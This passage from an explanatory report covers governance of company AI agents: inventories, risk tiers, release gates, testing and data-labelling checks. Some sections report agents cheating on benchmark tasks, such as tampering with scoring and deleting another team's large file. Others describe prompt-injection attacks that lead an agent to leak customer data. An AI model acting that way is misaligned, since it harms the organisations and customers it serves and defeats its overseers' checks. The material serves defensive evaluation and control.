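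The wording matters more than the sample size because the trade-press article describes the same 21% as having an inventory that lets them trace agents' actions to their source in real time, which is much harder than keeping a list up to date. Under either description, a registry could be up to date for the agents it lists and still omit half of the company's agents.

A second CSA survey drew 418 responses in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). At least half must therefore have given both answers, which is good evidence that confidence is a poor measure of accuracy.

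However, CSA's headline says that 82% of companies "have" unknown agents, when the figure counts companies that discovered such agents. Once discovered, those agents are no longer unknown, and a company that never searches won't find any, so the figure depends partly on how hard companies looked. The same survey found that 21% have a formal process for decommissioning agents, which is a separate finding from the 21% about registries.

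A third CSA survey, which the identity company Aembit commissioned, drew 228 responses. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, Aembit's chief executive says agents inherit human permissions and work under shared accounts. If that is common, a company that counts its agents by counting accounts will undercount them.

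Practitioners seem to agree that the inventory should come first. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that nearly everyone it studied thought a company needs to know which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. But all of this evidence is self-reported, and nobody compared the organisations' lists with the agents they were running.

### Inventories that auditors have checked

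Public AI inventories have had that kind of outside scrutiny, but they are an imperfect comparison. Most federal use cases probably change more slowly than a company's AI agents, and federal agencies update their public lists only once a year.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The agencies' explanations included staff errors and different readings of the instructions, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*.

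The IRS audit examined one inventory in more depth. It listed 126 active use cases in June 2025. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit. Many were also added late, including eleven that took one to two years or longer. One late addition, a tool that looks for possible insider threats, had been in development since November 2022 but wasn't added until June 2025.

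Other uses were missing altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, or several tools that gather online information for criminal cases. Officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. Procurement staff still had thousands of contracting documents to check for other uses. GAO found these omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials, which was enough to establish that the list was incomplete but not how many uses were missing. A company could similarly miss agents inside software it buys.

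Later federal inventories are better in some respects. Das and colleagues count 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Part of that growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the cause was a change in reporting, not a major change in use. Agencies also left fewer required answers blank. The share missing on who had developed a system fell from about a fifth in 2024 to under 3% in 2025.

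But some records got worse. Das and colleagues compared 548 uses for which agencies had to describe the data in both years, and found that 140 gained a description while 46 lost one. The Department of Justice accounted for 105 of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for 34 of the losses. The VA's 2024 entry for its Care Assessment Needs Score tool listed diagnoses, laboratory results and other data, and named race or ethnicity among the model's inputs. In 2025 the VA left those fields blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on reducing risks.

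Even matching entries for the same system from one year to the next is hard. The 2024 file had no identifiers, and 704 entries in 2025 lacked one, so Das and colleagues had to match entries by title, description and office. They could link 1,332 between the two years. Agencies may have dropped, renamed, merged or split the other 801 entries from 2024. A company can easily avoid this problem by giving each agent a permanent number and keeping old versions of its record.

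Agencies may also have a reason to describe their systems as low-risk. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the court's vice-president warns that an organisation can avoid some requirements by classifying a system as minimal risk. In the American inventories, Das and colleagues found that 44 of 272 matched uses left the top risk category between 2024 and 2025. For most of these changes, agencies gave no reason or only a template sentence.

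The Dutch auditors also compared the 433 AI systems that seventy government organisations reported to them with the public Algorithm Register, which listed only 5% of them. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every system has to be registered, so not all of the missing 95% are errors. Both lists came from the organisations' own declarations, so a system that an organisation had forgotten could be missing from both.

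### Estimating what both lists miss

A company can estimate how many agents are missing from both its list of declared agents and its list of discovered agents by checking how much the two lists overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a company has 400 declared agents, its scans detect 300, and 200 are on both lists. Two-thirds of the detected agents (200 of 300) are declared. If the same is true of all agents, the 400 declared agents are two-thirds of the total:

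400 × 300 / 200 = 600

The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different agents, so about 100 are on neither.

This assumes that a scan is equally likely to detect declared and undeclared agents. In practice, an agent on a standard company platform is easy to declare and easy to detect, while a script on a laptop is neither. The invented company below has the same three figures.

| Kind of agent | Actual number | Declared | Detected | On both lists |
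|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the company platform | 400 | 320 | 240 | 192 |
| Home-made | 600 | 80 | 60 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The formula still gives 600, but the company has 1,000 agents, and 500 of them are on neither list. The estimate is too low because the scans mostly find platform agents, which people had usually declared. The overlap makes the declared list look more complete than it is.

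Applying the formula to each kind of agent separately gives the right answer here, 400 and 600. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only eight agents. An overlap of five would have given an estimate of 960, and an overlap of twelve would have given 400. The company also has to know which kinds to separate, and no calculation will reveal agents that have no chance of appearing on either list.

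Two detection tools used instead of declarations can still miss the same agents if both rely on the same traces. Canale and Soulis compared their detector with a separate script on one author's workstation, and both tools found Claude Code. The script's evidence was a running program, an editor extension and an installed package. Both tools could miss a home-made agent that left none of these traces.

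Missed matches can push the estimate the other way, making it too high. If 50 of the 200 matches were missed because the lists used different names for the same agent, the formula would give 800. Both lists must also use the same unit and cover the same period. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as a count. If it is well above the number of known agents, the company has good reason to keep searching.

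### What a measured accuracy figure would require

To measure how complete its inventory is, a company would define what counts as one agent and choose a date. It would draw a random sample of the places where agents can run, including laptops, servers, cloud accounts and purchased software. Inspectors who had not seen the inventory would search each sampled place thoroughly, using logs from at least a week to catch agents that run only briefly. The inventory's completeness would be the percentage of the agents they found that were already listed in it.

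If the true share were around 90%, measuring it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence would require a sample of about 385 agents, and more if they clustered in a few teams. Inspecting 400 laptops at four hours each would take 1,600 hours, a full working year for one reviewer, and inspecting servers would add to that. The inspectors would also miss some agents, so the measured share would probably still be a little too high.

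A security team could run a cheaper test by creating 50 unregistered agents of different kinds and counting how many the company's searches find within a month. The test measures detection only for the kinds of agent the team thought to create.

A complete inventory can still contain errors, so the company would also need a second sample, drawn from the inventory itself, to estimate how many entries still correspond to a live agent and how many list the right owner, tools and permissions. It would need to repeat this check regularly. With 12,000 agent changes a year, the inventory would gain 600 errors a year if 5% of the changes required an update to the record that nobody made. An outdated description would do little harm, but a missing permission could lead an automated risk assessment to put the agent in too low a tier.

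## Assessing risk without a meeting for every agent

An agent's risk tier determines how much checking and human review the agent gets. Software can calculate the tier from the agent's record almost instantly, once someone has decided how much each field counts.

### Scoring three agents

IMDA lists ten risk factors, five for impact and five for likelihood, but doesn't assign them points, so a company has to create its own scoring system. Suppose the online shop gives each factor one to three points, adds up each group of five and multiplies the two sums. Scores then range from 25 to 225. The shop puts agents with up to 50 points in the low tier, those with up to 100 in the medium tier and the rest in the high tier.

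It has three agents to score:

- A search helper finds passages in internal manuals for staff and can't change anything.
- A refund agent reads customers' complaints and pays refunds of up to 50 euros without asking anyone. It passes suspicious cases to a second agent that looks for fraud.
- An applicant screener, which the shop bought from a supplier, reads job applications and ranks them for a recruiter.

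| Factor | Search helper | Refund agent | Applicant screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance for error | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to sensitive data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to affect outside systems | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Scope of actions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing actions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Impact** | **5** | **11** | **9** |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Task complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exposure to outside systems and content | 1 | 2 | 2 |
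| Supplied or run by another company | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| System complexity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Likelihood** | **5** | **10** | **10** |
| **Score and tier** | **25, low** | **110, high** | **90, medium** |

The script can take some of these points from the record, such as data sensitivity from the data classes. Somebody can label each tool's reversibility once, and every agent that uses the tool then gets the same points. Task complexity and tolerance for error still need judgement.

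Dayos, the company that automated its IT tickets, used only three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It scored types of ticket instead of the whole agent, so the same agent can close a password reset by itself but isn't allowed to make security changes. The shop could similarly put order lookups in the low tier and refund payments in the high tier, so the strictest checks don't slow down everything the refund agent does.

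### A legal rule alongside the score

The screener's place in the medium tier depends on a doubtful judgement. It gets one point for autonomy because a recruiter sees every ranking. But a recruiter with 400 ranked applications may read only the top 20, in which case the screener has in effect rejected the other 380. With three points for autonomy, its score would be 108, and it would move to the high tier.

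The EU AI Act lists employment screening as a high-risk use because of its purpose, regardless of how many points the shop assigns it. The shop would still have duties under the Act if its screening agent scored 90, and the refund agent's score of 110 doesn't create any. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that Singapore's framework doesn't sort systems into classes as the Act does, so a company that built its scoring only from Singapore's factors could miss whether the Act treats a system as high-risk.

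The shop can add a fixed rule that runs before the score:

```
if the purpose is on the Act's high-risk list:    high tier, send to a lawyer
if the agent reads job applications:              high tier, send to a lawyer
otherwise:                                        use the score
```

The second line is there because the first relies on the stated purpose and would miss the screener if the supplier described it as a tool that "summarises HR documents". The lawyer is there because a provider may judge that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk, and a script can't make that judgement.

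Adding a human checkpoint doesn't by itself take a system off the list. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's cases, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to notice when an agent misreads an unusual career path. That probably makes the agents safer, but a company using them in the EU would still need to determine their legal class.

### From a score to a list of risks

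The refund agent's owner needs to know what to fix, which a score of 110 doesn't show. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a method that does, called the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

The framework starts from 13 capabilities, such as running code, making business transactions and writing to outsiders in the organisation's name. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because many tools do the same thing, and a single tool can allow many actions. Each capability brings a set of risks from a shared register, and the agent's components and design add more. Every risk combines a source, a way of failing and a harm. For example, the refund agent's ability to make transactions might lead it to pay the same refund twice, which would cost the shop money.

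The developer declares the agent's capabilities. Somebody then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside any risk that falls below the company's threshold on either scale. Each remaining risk comes with recommended controls. The search helper would have a short list of risks and the refund agent a longer one. The screener has few capabilities, but its impact ratings would be high because Khoo and colleagues give hiring as an example of a sensitive use.

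The paper gives two hypothetical examples, each set in a different company. A research agent that searches the web starts with 38 risks, of which 10 remain after filtering by impact and likelihood, and these call for 17 controls. A coding agent that builds and deploys small web apps starts with 48 risks, of which 25 remain. The gap is partly due to the companies' different thresholds. The first keeps risks with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 4, while the second requires only 3 on both.

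Requiring high scores for both impact and likelihood can hide serious risks. The first company would set aside a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. A company could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

The ratings in these examples are Khoo and colleagues' own judgements. They have not tested the register against evidence or built software to apply it, and leave both to future work. Without such software the method is slow, because rating 48 risks for each of 2,000 agents would take 96,000 judgements.

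### Inspecting the code

Scores and risk lists both start from what an owner or supplier has declared. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, looked at the agent's code instead. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and identified settings that indicate how much freedom an agent has:

- whether it can run code that it writes itself
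- whether it runs in a container, which keeps it from changing the computer underneath
- whether a conversation between agents has a maximum length
- whether it consults a person always, only before ending, or never
- whether it keeps logs or shows users what it is doing

An inspector can read these settings without running the agent, which takes less effort than a live test and can't cause damage. If the refund agent's record listed human approval for every payment, but its code was set never to consult anyone, the shop would have a clear reason to escalate.

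Three researchers scored ten applications this way. They rated eight as able to take arbitrary actions by running code and seven as never consulting the user. Cihon and colleagues measured the researchers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.67 for the rules on conversations between agents, but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take.

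The weak result on actions is the most worrying, because an impact score depends heavily on actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often write their own tools or add other frameworks, which AutoGen's settings don't cover. The shop's 50-euro limit is probably in the refund tool's code or in the payment provider's account, so an inspector who checked only the framework's settings wouldn't find it.

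An agent's setting for when to consult a person can also be misleading. One agent may talk to the user while several others work unsupervised in the background. It also isn't obvious whether an agent that asks for approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every click.

People did all the scoring in this pilot, although a script could check most of the settings. The shop would need a new list of settings for each framework, and it couldn't inspect the screener unless the supplier shared its code. Changing the default settings may take less work. Most developers in the sample kept AutoGen's defaults, so a company that gives its developers a template with restrictive settings could expect many of them to keep those too.

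### Assessment by language models

A language model can read information that a scoring rule can't use, such as a purpose written in prose, the code of an unusual tool or a supplier's contract. In Deloitte's proposal for banks, models do most of the assessment through "Risk Agents". Each specialises in one type of risk and belongs to the bank's second line, the risk staff who are independent of the business.

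A policy agent first checks whether the bank permits the use. Each Risk Agent then reads the Specification, Deloitte's detailed version of an agent record, and follows a written method to classify the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. After other agents propose controls, Risk Agents judge whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, is acceptable. A separate service keeps a go or no-go decision, which can change whenever the Specification does. Cases above a set threshold go to human reviewers.

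Deloitte wants the Risk Agents to go through the same approval process as any other agent, and advises banks to start with types of risk that suit a structured assessment. For the refund agent, checking data access against a privacy policy would be a sensible start. Judging whether the refunds are fair to customers is harder and could wait.

Deloitte expects these agents to settle most cases with high confidence, but it gives no accuracy figures. Newer models are much stronger than the ones Kholkar and Ahuja tested, but assessing a whole agent is a bigger task than labelling one message. The record is also written by somebody who wants the agent approved, so it is partly an argument for approval. An owner who learns which phrases lead to a low tier can use them, and owners could pick up those phrases from the software that helps them complete the record, even if nobody intended that.

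A company can measure how accurate an assessor is before relying on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a comparable exercise in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI used a language model to search records of AI models' reasoning and actions for cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

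For Risk Agents, specialists could assess a few hundred agents without seeing the software's answers. The sample should include many high-tier agents, because missing those does the most harm. If the software correctly placed all 60 high-tier agents in a sample, the shop could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in twenty. Two specialists should assess each agent separately, since they may disagree as much as Cihon's raters did about actions. Where they disagree, there is no clear answer to check the software against.

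The three methods work best together. Fixed scoring is inexpensive to run and repeatable, and code inspection can catch a false declaration. Language models are most useful for fields that need reading and judgement, with the legal rule kept outside their control so that a persuasive record can't change how it is applied.

### Inheriting an assessment

Deloitte proposes letting agents that share a platform inherit the platform's assessment, which avoids a lot of repeated work. This is reasonable for properties that don't depend on what the agent does. For example, encryption on the platform protects the search helper and the refund agent equally well. But a finding about one part may no longer hold when somebody combines that part with another.

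Suppose the shop has approved a tool that reads customer records, because the data stays inside the company. It has also approved a tool that sends email, because the agents using it handle no personal data. A developer gives both tools to an agent that answers complaints. A customer, or somebody posing as one, can now write a complaint telling the agent to email other customers' addresses to an outside account. Both approvals were sound, but each relied on a condition that the other tool breaks.

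Khoo and colleagues call such cases combinatorial risks and list them among the risks that may remain after a company has applied its controls. A register that lists capabilities one by one will tend to miss them. Assessing every combination by hand isn't realistic, because 50 approved tools make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

A fixed-rule check can instead look for a dangerous combination of capabilities. The shop labels each tool by whether it brings in text written by outsiders, reads sensitive data or sends anything out. An agent whose tools cover all three labels needs a new assessment for data leaks rather than an inherited one. IMDA recommends a more thorough technique called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. This would also catch an agent that has only two of the labels but passes its output to an agent with the third.

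Two of IMDA's cases show where companies have stopped relying on earlier assessments. The pharmaceutical company MSD found that suppliers test their agents within their own platforms, but that actions crossing between platforms may not have been tested exhaustively. By default, it confines each supplier's agents to that supplier's platform. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents with very broad access to company information. When it built an agent for outsiders to talk to, it gave that agent a separate, selected set of data instead, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them.

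Inheritance also spreads mistakes. If the shop has misjudged the platform's logging, every agent on the platform has the same error in its assessment. Each inherited finding should point to the assessed version of the platform, so that a change to the platform can reopen the assessments that depend on it.

### When the model changes

Suppose a developer switches the refund agent to a cheaper model by editing one line of its settings. Its tools, permissions, data and purpose stay the same. Its score also stays at 110, because the choice of model isn't one of IMDA's ten factors.

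The refund agent may still behave very differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

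Cheating rates also differ between models from the same supplier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which are from the same generation, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Small differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

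These figures don't measure the chance that the refund agent will cheat, which depends on its own task and instructions. A model that does well on one hazard may do worse on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The refund agent reads complaints from strangers, so the shop has to consider both cheating and prompt injection.

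The figures are a good reason to test the refund agent again before the new model goes live. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both people and language models can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and builds cheats into the tasks so that software can detect when one is used. The shop could do the same with a test complaint that the refund agent can close quickly by refunding an order that was never placed. A refund on that order would prove that the agent cheated, and nobody would have to interpret its reasoning.

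IMDA recommends that companies define which changes trigger a review. These can be technical (a new model or tool), environmental (a new use for the agent), related to performance (odd behaviour or worse results) or regulatory (a new rule). It suggests that a model update may need a full governance review, while refining a prompt may need only a light one. This distinction is useful but not reliable, since the email agent's one-line edit about customer notes would probably count as a refinement and get only a light review.

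Fully reviewing every agent after every model update would also bring back the queue. If 1,500 of the shop's agents used one model, each update would require 12,000 hours of review, at eight hours per agent. The shop could instead test the new model once for general hazards, apply that result to all 1,500 agents, and run each agent's own tests automatically. People would then review only the agents whose results had changed.

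### Setting the escalation threshold

An automated assessor needs a rule for when to pass a case to a person. Deloitte calls for explicit thresholds but doesn't suggest any values. One way to find them is to compare the cost of a review with the expected cost of going without one. If *p* is the probability that clearing the agent would be a mistake, *L* the cost of that false clearance and *c* the cost of a review, the shop should escalate when

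p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose a review costs 500 euros. If wrongly clearing the search helper would cost 2,000 euros, the shop should review it only if the chance that the assessor is wrong exceeds 25%. That threshold falls to 1% for the refund agent, where the loss would be 50,000 euros, and to 0.1% for the screener, where it would be 500,000 euros. To show with 95% confidence that an assessor is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, the shop would need about 3,000 similar cases with no errors. It will never have that many applicant screeners, so it should send all of them to a person, as the legal rule already requires.

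The estimate of *p* has to come from past cases with known answers, because a model that reports 99% confidence may be wrong far more than 1% of the time. Suppose the shop has 1,000 agents similar to the refund agent and has checked how often the assessor was wrong at each level of confidence.

| Assessor's confidence | Agents | Share wrongly cleared without review | Cost of reviewing them all | Expected loss without review |
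|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 0.5% | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Medium | 150 | 4% | €75,000 | €300,000 |
| Low | 50 | 30% | €25,000 | €750,000 |

The shop should review the 200 agents with medium or low confidence, at a cost of 100,000 euros, and clear the other 800 without review. It can expect to clear four of those 800 wrongly. Reviewing all 800 to prevent these errors would cost twice as much as the errors themselves.

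This assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they caught only 80%, each review would be worth less, and the refund agent's threshold would rise from 1% to 1.25%. The threshold also rises when the review team is busy, because each needless review then delays a useful one.

The formula also treats errors as independent, but software tends to repeat its errors. An assessor that misjudges one payment tool may wrongly clear every agent that uses it. The shop can limit the damage by having a person review the first few agents that use any new tool, regardless of the assessor's confidence.

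The shop also needs to review a random sample of the agents it has cleared, because otherwise it would learn about false clearances only when something went wrong. Reviewing 40 of the 800 would cost 20,000 euros. If the true error rate were 10%, the sample would almost certainly include at least one mistake. At the expected rate of 0.5%, it would include none about 82% of the time, and at 1%, it would include none about 67% of the time. A sample of 40 can therefore show that an assessor is making far too many mistakes, but the shop would have to combine many samples to notice that the error rate had doubled.

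## Checks built into software releases and data pipelines

Risk tiers have no effect if developers can release an agent without one. Companies can prevent this by adding checks to two kinds of pipeline, or automated sequence of steps, that many already run. A release pipeline takes code from a developer's computer through tests to live use. A data pipeline takes data from its source, such as an online order form, through a series of tables to the person or program that uses it.

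An agent needs compliance checks in both its release pipeline and its data pipelines. Release checks run only when somebody changes the agent, and an agent that passed in January can start receiving new kinds of data in March with no change to its code.

### Five steps at the gate

A deployment gate is an automated step that stops a release unless the required checks and approvals are present. Suppose the online shop's developer submits the one-line edit that moves the refund agent to a cheaper model. The gate then does the following:

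1. It reads the agent record and compares it with the new version. If the code contains a tool that the record doesn't list, the release stops. Mavračić proposes running the Policy Card validator at this point, so that a badly formed card also blocks the release.
2. It verifies the approvals. The refund agent is in the high tier, so a named person must have approved this exact version, and an approval for the old model doesn't count.
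3. It runs the agent's tests, including the complaint about an order that nobody placed.
4. It sets up logging, monitoring and access rights from the approved record.
5. It releases the agent, first to a small share of customers, or it stops and reports which rule failed.

The fourth step comes from Deloitte's proposal for banks, which would also have the pipeline enter the agent in the bank's database of technology assets. An agent can be recorded as having logging even when logging is off. If the gate creates the settings itself, the record and the running agent at least match at first.

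For the last step, *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) suggests halting a staged release if the error rate rises more than 2% above the old version's. This rule would catch an agent that crashes, but it would miss one that pays refunds to the wrong people unless the company counts those refunds as errors.

Approvals need protection when an AI agent writes code and asks to release it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent collect signed statements from the test system, the code review system and the security scanner. Each statement includes an expiry time and the request's number, so the agent can't reuse old results. A central program verifies the signatures and then applies a policy, such as requiring at least two approvals. This prevents the agent from vouching for itself, but a valid signature doesn't show that the test was rigorous.

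### How many test runs are enough

One clean run of an agent is weak evidence that its next run will be too, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict to the gate's pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when more runs are needed to decide.

Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. A suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, checking a single change would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

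That estimate applies to expensive agents. Bhardwaj's own experiments, on three scenarios and five models, took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient cut the number of runs by 78%. A company needs to measure its own cost per run before deciding how much testing it can afford.

A hundred runs are also too few to rule out rare violations. If the refund agent breaks no rules in those runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 violations in a month with 10,000 complaints.

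False alarms also add up. If each of the 50 scenarios had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of harmless changes would fail at least one. To avoid blocking most harmless changes, the gate would need stronger evidence before failing a scenario, and therefore more runs.

### Emergency fixes and exceptions

Suppose the refund agent starts paying every refund twice on a Saturday night, and the full gate takes six hours. The shop should be able to switch the agent off or return to the last approved version without waiting for the gate. But the old version won't help if the fault came from outside, such as a change at the payment provider.

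Somebody then has to write a fix in a hurry, when mistakes are most likely. @Scale (2026), describing Meta's operations, warns that emergency fixes can themselves destabilise systems. A sensible compromise is to let one authorised person release a change that only removes something from the agent, such as its payment tool. A change that adds a tool or more access would still go through the whole gate.

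The emergency version could expire after 48 hours unless it passes the full set of checks by then. Other exceptions also need an end date, along with an owner and a reason. The shop should count all exceptions. If a team sends a tenth of its releases through the emergency route, either its agents are unusually fragile or the normal route is too slow.

### One customer table, five checks

The shop's website collects each customer's name, home address, birthday and delivery notes. A data pipeline copies this data every night into a customer table that analysts and agents can query. During the copy, software checks the data and attaches labels that later steps can read.

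| Check | What it tests | Label it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Whether a column holds personal data | "Personal" on all four columns |
| Quality | Missing, duplicate or impossible values, such as a birthday in 2031 | Date of the check and share of rows that failed |
| Purpose | Which uses the shop has approved and the customer has accepted | "Delivery" on name, address and notes; "birthday discount" on birthday |
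| Retention | How long the shop may keep the data | A deletion date on each row |
| Region | Where the shop may store and process the data | "EU only" on the table |

Automated compliance checks are older than AI agents. *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking* (2020) lists tasks that software can take over once a company describes its data use in machine-readable form, such as checking whether a customer's consent covers an operation and whether a transfer abroad breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In *GDPR Compliance in the Context of Continuous Integration* (2020), researchers built scripts that automatically inspected the cloud systems of a company called DataCorp every week. The scripts listed each problem with its location and the relevant GDPR principle.

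Agents make the region check harder. The customer table may never leave a data centre in Frankfurt, but if the email agent sends an address to a model running in Virginia, the address has left the EU. Bandara and colleagues point out that outside logging services may also keep copies of the model's inputs. The "EU only" label therefore has to apply to the agent's model provider and logs as well as the database.

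### How well software recognises personal data

Every later check relies on the classification. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) tested several detectors on 2,061 hand-labelled columns from 66 real tables. Google's commercial detector looked for known patterns, while the language models first identified the type of data and then used the rest of the table to judge whether the data was sensitive.

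| Detector | Sensitive columns it found | Share of its flags that were right | Seconds per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DLP | 63% | 53% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 94% | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 94% | 73% | 1.62 |

At a company with 1,000 sensitive columns and a similar mix of data, Qwen3 14B would miss 60 of them and wrongly flag about 350 others. Google's detector would miss 370 and wrongly flag about 560. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

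Detection rates don't transfer well from one kind of data to another. Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio found 62% of the sensitive columns in that test, but 97% of the scanned documents containing a US Social Security number in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). Amazon's detector found 77% of those documents and Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. None of the four detectors in that study covered seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive data the researchers were looking for, so the researchers labelled the documents by hand.

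A detector can also score better on public test data than on a company's own data. In *Mind the Data Gap* (2024), older language models labelling columns had a recall of 88.8% on a public benchmark and 70.0% on data from a real company. *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann, 2025) found that one detector did very well on the dataset it had been trained on and poorly on others. The shop should therefore have people label a few hundred of its own columns and test the detector on those.

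Some columns are personal only in combination with others. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues give the example of a device number, which looks harmless until somebody links it to a list of which employee has each device. Other columns look personal but aren't. In Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026), a column called "age" held the time left before a temporary file was deleted. Rewording the model's prompt didn't reliably fix the mistake, but showing the model the code that used the column did.

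Meta classifies about 85% of its data with fixed rules, which take a few milliseconds per item, and sends the other 15% to a language model that uses roughly 400 times as much compute per item. On those figures, the model accounts for almost 99% of the compute, so Meta has a strong reason to turn the model's stable decisions into new rules. A person must approve any rule that could weaken protection. People also review cases where the model has low confidence, where three further model-based judgements disagree, or where hiding one weak clue changes the answer.

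Meta describes one broad new rule that increased the share of data classified automatically but missed more of the data in a sensitive category. Meta caught this in a trial run before the rule took effect. It doesn't publish its overall error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often such mistakes get through.

### How a label reaches a copy

Few agents read the original customer table. A nightly job may combine it with the day's orders to make a delivery list, and another job may count orders per postcode. Software needs lineage to label these derived tables. Lineage is the record of where data came from and what happened to it.

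Meta (2025) collects lineage by analysing logged database queries to find which tables each one read and wrote. For other programs, it analyses the code and compares samples of the data going in and coming out. If a user's religion goes in as "Buddhist" and the same word appears in a log, the match is strong evidence of a flow. Nothing matches when two religions go in and the number 2 comes out, so a person may have to decide whether the number still reveals anything.

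Tracing data flows can go wrong even for database queries. *LINEAGEX* (2025) reports that existing tools often get the links between columns wrong when they lack a description of the tables. Tracing also depends on cataloguing the data first. Meta spent several years listing and labelling its millions of data assets before it could trace flows between them.

Data lineage makes it possible to apply a dataset's labels to data derived from it. Meta's Policy Zones system requires derived data to be at least as restricted as its source (Meta, 2025). If an engineer's query reads a table labelled as messaging data and writes to a table without that label, the system blocks the query or, when the intention is clear, adds the label itself. It checks tens of millions of data flows a day.

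Applied strictly, this rule would eventually label almost everything. Even the shop's postcode table, which contains only totals, would count as personal. Meta therefore lets engineers remove a label under set conditions, such as a review by an expert. Those conditions matter because the total for a postcode with only one customer is a record of that customer's shopping.

Turning on such a system can also break working data flows. To avoid this, Meta first runs a new rule in a mode that only logs violations. Its tools then simulate enforcement and suspend the rule for existing flows that would fail, and engineers work through the suspensions one by one. This is a practical way to start, but some flows continue to violate the rule until the engineers finish, and Meta doesn't say how long that usually takes.

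### What the agent's query returns

The email agent's registered purpose is delivery. When it queries the customer table, the database can compare that purpose with the label on each column. The database has to use the agent's login to look up the purpose in the agent's record, rather than rely on the agent to state it.

Mangtani, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Data Governance in the World of Agents*, describe four possible responses at Meta: allow, aggregate, redact and deny. At the shop, they might work like this:

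| Registered purpose | Request | Response | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Name and address for one order | Allow | The name and address |
| Delivery | Name, address and birthday | Redact | The name and address, with the birthday marked "withheld" |
| Sales planning | Order notes mentioning late parcels | Aggregate | "312 notes this month" |
| Sales planning | Every customer's name and address | Deny | An error that names the rule |

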